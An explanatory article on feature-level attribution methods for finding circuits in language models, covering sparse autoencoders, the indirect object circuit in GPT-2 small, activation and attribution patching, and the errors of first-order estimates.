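# Feature-level attribution methods for finding small circuits in language models

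## Features, patching and the indirect object task

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one particular behaviour. Feature-level attribution methods are techniques for finding circuits in large language models. They score each feature by how much it contributes to the behaviour. Features are directions in the model's internal activations that a separate training run has identified. Researchers keep the highest-scoring features, often a fixed number, as a candidate circuit. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn trained networks back into algorithms a person can follow.

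### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds a linear function of what sits where the weights are large. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a wide bank of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. Layer $i$ updates the stream as

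$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all.

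Heads and MLPs influence one another by writing to the residual stream and reading from it, so one can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and these connections as edges. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by knocking out every node outside it and checking whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. To knock out a node, they replace its output with its average output over a reference set of prompts. They use the average instead of zero, which would be simpler, because later layers may rely on the average as a constant offset and because zeros gave noisy results.

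### Why researchers replace heads and neurons with features

Most heads and neurons, the obvious nodes for such a graph, have several unrelated roles, a property called polysemanticity. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand and estimated that at least 90% of them are polysemantic. Finding that such a head is part of a circuit doesn't show which of its roles matters there.

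Superposition is a common explanation for why single neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) takes it as a starting point. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $d$ concepts has to use directions that overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. On this hypothesis, a concept is a direction spread across many neurons, so one neuron can help represent several concepts.

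The same sparsity suggests a way to undo the mixing. If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then it should be possible to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that attempts this for one place in the model. Given an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \text{(encoding)}$$

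$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = \sum_i z_i v_i + b_{dec} \qquad \text{(decoding)}$$

$$\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x} \qquad \text{(error term)}$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$. Each column $v_i$ of the decoding matrix is the direction of one feature, $z_i$ is that feature's activation value on this token, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

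$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |z_i|$$

so the first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original and the second pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the trade between them. In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on the attention layers of GPT-2 small, about 20 features or fewer were active on an average token.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations, and the reconstruction errors still made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. They keep each error as a separate node alongside the features, so the sum of features, bias and error equals the original activation exactly, and the rewritten model computes the same outputs as the original. These error nodes have no interpretation, but the model can depend heavily on them. When the researchers deleted the error nodes of the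 residual stream, performance on their grammar tasks collapsed.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses the same encode-and-decode scheme for a different purpose. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, treat SAEs and transcoders as one family whose members differ in where they read and what they reconstruct. An SAE reconstructs the activation it took in. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what that layer will put out, so that its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed into a method for finding circuits, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

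$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activation values of the features that read from $x^{\ell}$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The error term is $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. Training again combines squared error, now summed over layers, with a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer writing shortens circuits because a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

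Without error correction, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model matched the original model's top next token on 50% of their test prompts, which excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the measured errors back in, which restores the exact output. But a CLT can produce the same outputs as the original model through a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy example with a known answer, in which a CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that behaves identically. The usual sparsity penalties can favor this replacement. Evidence that it also happens in real language models is so far preliminary.

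A CLT also leaves the attention heads unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they trace a circuit, so their graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. They report that this makes the graph nearly useless in many cases. The limitation matters for the indirect object task, on which researchers most often compare these methods, because attention heads perform most of the known steps in that task.

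### Indirect object identification

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, while the indirect object, Mary, appears once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

The standard measure of success is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one:

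$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because many other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference leaves those words out and compares only the two names.

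Most methods also need a corrupted prompt, a matched sentence in which the right answer changes or disappears. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats and no answer is clearly right. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) instead change only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

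The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can detect, because comparing two prompts reveals only components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list what several corruptions of the IOI sentence trace. Swapping the roles of the two names reveals components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. It does not reveal a component that registers only that a name is repeated, because both versions repeat a name. Replacing all the names with three different ones removes the repetition, so it reveals that component too.

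### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues manually found a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs the task. In outline, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discounts the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Copies information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
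| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Produces the same signal by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last word | Attends to the second "John" and lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of that name |
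| Negative name mover | 2 | last word | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last word | Takes over from the name movers when they are knocked out |

They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly and then the heads that affect those heads. The evidence is strongest for the name movers, which put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, they passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's output matrices and looked at the resulting logits. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

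The name movers attend to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads, which send them two signals about John. One carries the identity of the repeated name and the other carries its position. By patching in versions where one signal or both were wrong, Wang and colleagues could fit the resulting logit difference with a simple sum:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

$S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. $S_{tok}$ is defined the same way for the name's identity, except that it can also be 0, for a random name. Position has more than twice the effect of identity, so this part of the circuit relies mostly on where the name appears in the sentence.

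The researchers did not expect to find backup heads. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to do the copying. They kept the eight with the largest effect. Four of those resemble ordinary name movers, and the other four behave in various ways that nobody has fully described. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this. A head can matter a great deal even when removing it has little effect, which distorts any score based on removing components one at a time.

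The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when all other attention heads are knocked out, but it is not a full account of how the model does the task. Removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently, with discrepancies of up to 3.09 in logit difference. The study also left the MLP layers in place without explaining them, although the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out. This makes the circuit an awkward reference for judging CLT features, which replace the MLPs, but it is still the best available. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, mainly because its discoverers characterised it by hand and knocked out groups of heads as well as single ones.

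### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching measures how much one component matters by giving it the value it had on a different prompt. Take the name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), with the Mary and John sentence as the clean prompt and the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence as the corrupted one. Patching from corrupted to clean goes by the name of noising:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
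2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored value and let all later layers compute as usual.
3. Record how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls below its value in an ordinary clean run.

Denoising goes the other way. One stores the head's output from the clean run, inserts it into the corrupted run and records how much of the logit difference comes back. Writing $c$ for the component,

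$$\text{noising effect} = \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean},\ c \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted},\ c \leftarrow \text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})$$

Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect by $\mathrm{LD}(\text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})$, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

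Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two as mirror images, and their results can differ widely. For head 9.9, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a noising effect of 0.294 and a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of any head, across 1,000 prompt pairs. Part of the reason is that the head's stored clean output already reflects the computation of every earlier layer, including the S-inhibition heads, so denoising attributes their contribution to 9.9.

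The duplicate token heads show the opposite pattern. Noising them hurts performance, but denoising them does almost nothing, because restoring the signal that a name has occurred before doesn't help in a sentence where "Mary" never appears.

The same operation works on a single feature. Instead of replacing a head's whole output, one changes the activation value of feature $j$ from $z_j$ to its value $\bar{z}_j$ on the other prompt, which shifts the model's activation along one direction:

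$$x' = x + (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,v_j$$

The other features and the error term keep their original values. Cunningham and colleagues patched sets of features this way in Pythia-410M, a small open model, using IOI prompts and versions of them with the indirect object's name changed. They needed fewer SAE features than principal components, the directions of greatest variance, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed sentence. This is decent evidence that learned features divide this behaviour into more useful parts than principal components do, though they intervened on one layer at a time.

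Even exact patching recovers only part of the known circuit. Zhang and Nanda denoised every head of GPT-2 small one at a time, using the corruption that swaps the second name, and counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Measuring effects by logit difference, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads.

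### The cost of exact patching

Each component needs its own forward pass, which is one complete run of the model on the prompt. This takes little compute for 144 heads, but there are far more features to test. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports counts for CLTs on two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries hold about 524,000 features for Llama and 426,000 for Gemma. Most features are at zero on any given prompt, and those at zero on both prompts need no patching. But the unit to test is the feature occurrence, which is one feature active at one token position of one prompt, and an average prompt had 4,188 of these in the Llama model and 5,190 in the Gemma model.

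Exact patching therefore takes more than 4,000 forward passes for a single short sentence, or more than eight million for the smaller model alone over the 2,000 IOI prompts in their experiments. Chen and colleagues estimate that having language models describe a feature and grade the description costs about 2.35 US cents, or roughly 98 dollars for everything active on one Llama prompt. Keeping only 100 occurrences reduces this to at most 2.35 dollars, but requires knowing which 100 to keep. Gradients can be used to estimate the effect of patching every occurrence at once, from a handful of passes.

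## How attribution patching scores every feature at once

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component of a model from just two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* (2023). It measures how steeply the output changes with each activation and assumes that this slope stays constant up to the patched value.

### From an experiment to a slope

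Take one component $c$, such as the output of head 9.9 at the last word of the Mary and John sentence, and treat the logit difference as a function of that output alone:

$$f(a) = \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean},\ c \leftarrow a)$$

Inserting the clean value changes nothing, so $f(a_{clean})$ is the clean logit difference. Inserting the corrupted value is the noising experiment, so the noising effect is $f(a_{clean}) - f(a_{corr})$. Exact patching needs a new forward pass to compute $f(a_{corr})$.

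A first-order Taylor expansion estimates that term without the pass. Close to the clean value, a smooth function looks like a flat surface whose slope is the gradient, $\nabla f$. The gradient has one entry for each entry of $a$, which gives the change in the logit difference per unit of change in that entry. Following the surface to the corrupted value gives

$$f(a_{corr}) \approx f(a_{clean}) + \nabla f(a_{clean}) \cdot (a_{corr} - a_{clean})$$

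and rearranging gives the attribution score:

$$\text{noising effect} \approx \nabla f(a_{clean}) \cdot (a_{clean} - a_{corr})$$

Neither factor on the right requires a patched run. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained. It starts at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule, and on its way to the earliest layers it has to compute the gradient at every activation in between. Training needs these values only as a step towards updating the weights. Attribution patching stores them:

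1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the logit difference of the clean run and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two activations by its gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products.

The estimate of the denoising effect uses the same activation difference but takes the gradient from the corrupted run. Nanda described the denoising version, while most later feature-level work starts from the clean run. Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. In the order used here, a positive score means the component's clean value supports the correct answer.

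Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers of 25 heads. A prompt of 100 tokens has 120,000 combinations of head and position, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total, or roughly 30,000 times less compute. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads position by position.

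Scores also add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the gradient at an early component includes its influence through later ones. If a head in layer 7 acts only through a head in layer 8, both scores include the same change in the output.

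Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching. Missing an important component is worse here than flagging an unimportant one, because the check removes false alarms. In his test on the IOI task, the estimates agreed well with exact patching for attention head outputs and recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for whole residual stream vectors, where patching makes a much larger change.

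The output metric must also have a nonzero gradient at the starting point. Some earlier circuit research used the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run. The gradient there is zero, and every component would score zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

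### Scoring connections

A high score for a head doesn't show which later components use its output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses edge attribution patching, which scores the edges between components in the model's graph.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so what a later component $v$ reads is a sum with one term for each earlier component $u$. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ means changing $u$'s term in the version that $v$ reads, while every other component still reads the clean one. Because the terms simply add, a small change to one of them has the same effect as an equal change to the whole sum. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at $v$'s input:

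$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\,\mathrm{LD} \cdot (u_{clean} - u_{corr})$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every input, and scoring each edge then takes a single dot product. Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by the absolute value of that average and keep the top $k$.

Edge attribution patching was tested on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand: indirect object identification (IOI), completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing an end year later than a given start year. The main comparison was with ACDC, which goes through the graph and tests edges with activation patching. Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges best on two tasks, and ACDC did best on the third when it used the KL divergence. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had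 absolute scores above 0.25.

This success came despite inaccurate estimates of the individual effects. On the Python task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, estimated and exact effects correlated weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). A ranking can evidently be useful even if its estimates are rough, as long as the important edges end up near the top. Syed and colleagues point out that the reference circuits are imperfect too. They suggest using the quickly computed ranking to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which beat edge attribution patching alone on the Python task.

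### The score of a feature

For SAE features, the calculation becomes simpler. Patching feature $j$ shifts the model's activation $x$ by $(\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,v_j$, where $v_j$ is the feature's decoder direction. Putting that change into the formula for the noising effect gives

$$\text{score}_j = (z_j - \bar{z}_j)\,(v_j \cdot g), \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathrm{LD}$$

The first factor is how much more active the feature is on the clean prompt. The second is the estimated change in the logit difference per unit of the feature's activation.

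Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. A feature has the direction $(1, 2)$, its activation value is 3 higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.1)$. The dot product of the direction and the gradient is $1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, so the score is $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$. Giving the feature its corrupted value should lower the logit difference by about 2.1. A feature with the direction $(1, -5)$ would score zero however active it was, because its dot product with this gradient is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. A feature that is equally active on both prompts also scores zero, whatever its direction.

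All features in one dictionary share the gradient $g$ at a given token, so multiplying the decoder matrix by that one vector gives the second factor for the whole dictionary at once. The scores also account for everything at that point in the model. The activation is the sum of its features, a constant and the error term $\varepsilon$, and the constant cancels when one subtracts the two prompts:

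$$g \cdot (x - \bar{x}) = \sum_j \text{score}_j + g \cdot (\varepsilon - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

The left side is the score of the whole activation. The right side splits that score exactly into the scores of the features and the score of the error, which measures how much of the estimated effect the dictionary fails to capture. Marks and colleagues noticed that better SAEs left a smaller proportion of the effect in the errors, and suggested adapting this into a measure of SAE quality.

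Many features remain even after excluding those that are zero on both prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs on the residual stream after each layer, and reports that between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example have a nonzero score.

### Signs, prompts and positions

To rank features, researchers need one number per feature, so they have to decide how to treat negative scores and how to combine scores across prompts and tokens.

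The sign of a score often reflects the component's role. In the IOI circuit, Syed and colleagues found that edges from the name movers mostly support the correct name, while those from the negative name movers mostly oppose it. Edge scores for heads further from the output, such as the induction and S-inhibition heads, were centred on zero. A researcher who only wants to know what produces the right answer can keep the components with the largest positive scores. A circuit that behaves like the full model must also include those with strong negative scores. Ranking by absolute value keeps both.

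Averaging scores over prompts before taking absolute values can give a different ranking from taking absolute values first. If a feature scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, its average score is zero and it drops out of the ranking. Taking absolute values first gives an average of 2, which could put it near the top. Averaging first favours features with a consistent role across the task, while taking absolute values first also keeps features whose role depends on the prompt.

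Token positions raise a similar problem. Marks and colleagues use two rules:

- When all prompts follow one template, so that the third word always plays the same part, they treat a feature at each position as a separate node and average each node's score over the prompts.
- When the prompts have no common structure, they first add up a feature's scores over all positions and then average over the prompts, so each feature appears once.

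Adding up positions makes it possible to compare prompts of different lengths, but it hides where a feature acts, and opposite effects at two positions cancel. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the second approach for IOI, restricted to a set $T$ of positions that matter for the task:

$$A_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts}} \sum_{t \in T} (z_{j,t} - \bar{z}_{j,t})\,(v_j \cdot g_t)$$

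The method then sorts the features by the absolute value of $A_j$. A feature that supports Mary at one word and John at another can have a score near zero because the two effects cancel, even if both are large.

### Sparse Feature Circuits

Marks and colleagues turned feature scores into a complete procedure for finding circuits. They applied it to Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and later to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. For Pythia, they trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For Gemma, they used SAEs with 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

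Their main test was subject-verb agreement. A clean prompt such as "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", and the corrupted prompt changes only whether "athlete" is singular or plural. The metric is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, which equals their logit difference. They used four sentence structures, with the verb directly after the subject, inside a relative clause, after a relative clause, or after a prepositional phrase.

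At each site, the method uses a dictionary to rewrite the activation as the sum of features, a bias and an error term, so that the backward pass can reach individual features. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so if backpropagation treats it as a function of the features, the error cancels any change a feature makes to the reconstruction, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. The method therefore treats the error as a constant when computing the features' gradients. This alone would stop gradients from reaching the layers below, so the method copies the gradient directly from the rebuilt activation to the original one.

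Every feature and error term gets a score, and those whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value become nodes of the circuit. An error term is a whole vector but counts as one node. The first-order score underestimated effects in early layers, so for the reported experiments Marks and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average of the gradients at ten points between the two activation values, a correction known as integrated gradients.

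**Scoring edges.** The score of an edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ combines the change in $u$, its direct influence on $d$, and the influence of $d$ on the metric $m$:

$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{nodes between fixed}} \cdot (u_{clean} - u_{corr})$$

If $u$ is 3 higher on the clean prompt, each unit of $u$ directly adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.4 to the metric, the edge scores $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The middle factor is computed with all nodes between $u$ and $d$ held constant, so an indirect route through a third feature doesn't count towards the direct edge. A second threshold, usually about a tenth of the first, removes weak edges.

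To evaluate a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value at that position and measured faithfulness on sentences they had not used to find the circuit. Faithfulness is 0 when every node is set to its average and 1 for the full model. To check that the circuit was complete, they also knocked out only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the rest of the model should score near zero.

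| Model | Feature nodes that explain most of the performance | Neurons needed to explain half | Neurons to knock out to eliminate the performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 | hundreds |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 | thousands |

Knocking out only a few features was enough to eliminate performance in both models, even with all the error terms left in place.

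The table makes the contrast between features and neurons look clearer than it is. Some nodes in the feature circuit are error terms, each a whole vector of activation that the features don't explain. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP layers did less damage than removing those of the residual stream. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones. Their "neurons" include single entries of the residual stream and attention outputs as well as MLP neurons. The conclusion in the title of a more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is hard to reconcile with such a large advantage for features.

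Feature circuits are easier to interpret than neuron circuits. Human raters, recruited from an online community of machine learning researchers, rated the interpretability of Pythia's components from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features with the highest scores on the agreement task averaged 62.3, while the corresponding neurons averaged 30.2.

To keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, the researchers accepted a faithfulness of only 0.21, which leaves most of the performance unexplained. These circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model chooses the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active through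 a whole noun phrase to track its number. In each model, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of their features, so the models seem to handle the two structures in much the same way.

In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the scores are useful for changing a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The task has no natural corrupted prompts, so they instead estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features. They inspected each by hand, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched those off.

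On a balanced set of biographies, switching off the 55 features raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data, with the 55 features still off, raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, switching off 43 of 46 features raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, though retraining brought it to 95.0%. These results are good evidence that the scores identify features the classifier relies on. They don't show that the list is complete, and the method also depended on a person's judgement of each feature.

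### In-context learning in a larger model

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the procedure to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow". The researchers used 23 such tasks, including translation, naming capitals and changing verb tenses. The original procedure needed several changes to work on them.

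They sorted the tokens into types, such as the inputs, arrows and outputs of the example pairs, and made one node for each combination of feature and token type. For instance, a feature's effects at all the arrow tokens are added together but kept separate from its effects at output tokens. This is a compromise between keeping every position separate and merging them all, and it suits prompts that repeat one pattern.

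Scoring only the model's prediction for the last pair gave misleading results, because features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the other pairs. The researchers suspect that the features' effect on those pairs was lost as gradients shrank during backpropagation, or that the last prediction relies more on copying from earlier in the prompt. They measured the loss over every pair except the first, which gives more weight to the features that carry out the task.

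They set removed features to zero instead of to their average, reasoning that most features are zero most of the time.

The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18. Earlier layers mostly process individual words, and the estimated effects there agreed less well with the exact ones.

They also simplified the computation. They ran one forward and one backward pass on the model without inserting dictionaries into it, stored the activations and gradients, and calculated the feature scores afterwards. Their dictionaries were SAEs for the residual stream and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLP layers.

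Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 across the tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare this to the harder cases of the original study, but the two numbers measure somewhat different things, since one study sets removed features to zero and the other sets them to their average value. Because of the restriction to later layers, a 500-node circuit also covers less than half of the model. When they removed features only in layers 11 and 12, circuits of just 10 to 60 nodes reached the same faithfulness.

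Breaking a task required removing several hundred features, whereas tens had been enough in the agreement experiments. One likely reason is redundancy, since the researchers often saw several features competing for the same role. The circuits were still specific to their tasks. Removing a task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 had little effect on most other tasks. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as translation between different pairs of languages.

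The circuits contained two kinds of features that work together. Task-execution features, which the researchers had first found by another method, activate just before the model produces an answer, with about 90% of their total activation on the arrows. Task-detection features activate when an example has just shown the task, with about 97% of their activation on the outputs of the example pairs. In most tasks, switching off the strongest detection feature while holding the attention patterns fixed substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution feature. The effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form, and the researchers have no explanation for either.

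## Where the first-order score errs and how it is corrected

Attribution patching is exact only if the output changes linearly as a component moves from its original value to its patched one. Several parts of a transformer are nonlinear, including the MLP neurons. The softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1, levels off when one weight is close to 1. Normalisation layers rescale the residual stream before it enters each head or MLP. The size of the error depends on how far the patch moves the activation and on what lies between the component and the output.

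### A feature that wrongly scores zero

Suppose the metric depends on a feature's activation value $f$ as

$$M(f) = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1)$$

and patching moves $f$ from 0 to 3. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the metric is flat everywhere below $f = 1$. Its gradient at 0 is zero, and the first-order estimate is $0 \times 3 = 0$. The feature lands at the bottom of the ranking, next to features that do nothing.

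Taking the gradient at the other end, $f = 3$, gives a different wrong answer. The gradient there is 1, so moving from 3 back to 0 appears to change the metric by 3.

Integrated gradients gives the correct value in this case because it averages the gradient along the whole path. The gradient is 0 over the first third of the path and 1 over the rest, so the average is $2/3$ and the estimate is $2/3 \times 3 = 2$.

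A second-order correction instead adds a term for how fast the gradient is changing at the starting point:

$$M'(0) \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} M''(0) \times 3^2 = 0 + 0 = 0$$

The gradient isn't changing at 0 either, so the correction adds nothing. No measurement close to 0 can reveal a threshold at 1.

The second-order term works well when the metric's second derivative is roughly constant. If $M(f) = f^2$ and $f$ moves from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The first-order estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the second-order term adds the missing $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. Real models fall between these two examples. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so their gradients are rarely exactly zero, but they can be much smaller than the average slope between the original and patched values.

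### Averaging gradients along the path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to measure how much each part of a network's input contributes to its prediction. For an activation that moves from $a$ to $a'$, the method takes $m$ evenly spaced steps and averages the gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{k}{m}(a' - a)\right)$$

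In the ReLU example, five steps give 2.4 and ten steps give 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

The computation required depends on how many components move at once. Moving one component at a time estimates its isolated effect, and the estimate approaches the exact patching result as the steps get smaller. But every component then needs its own series of passes, which removes most of the computational savings over patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and about 25 GPU-days for one task.

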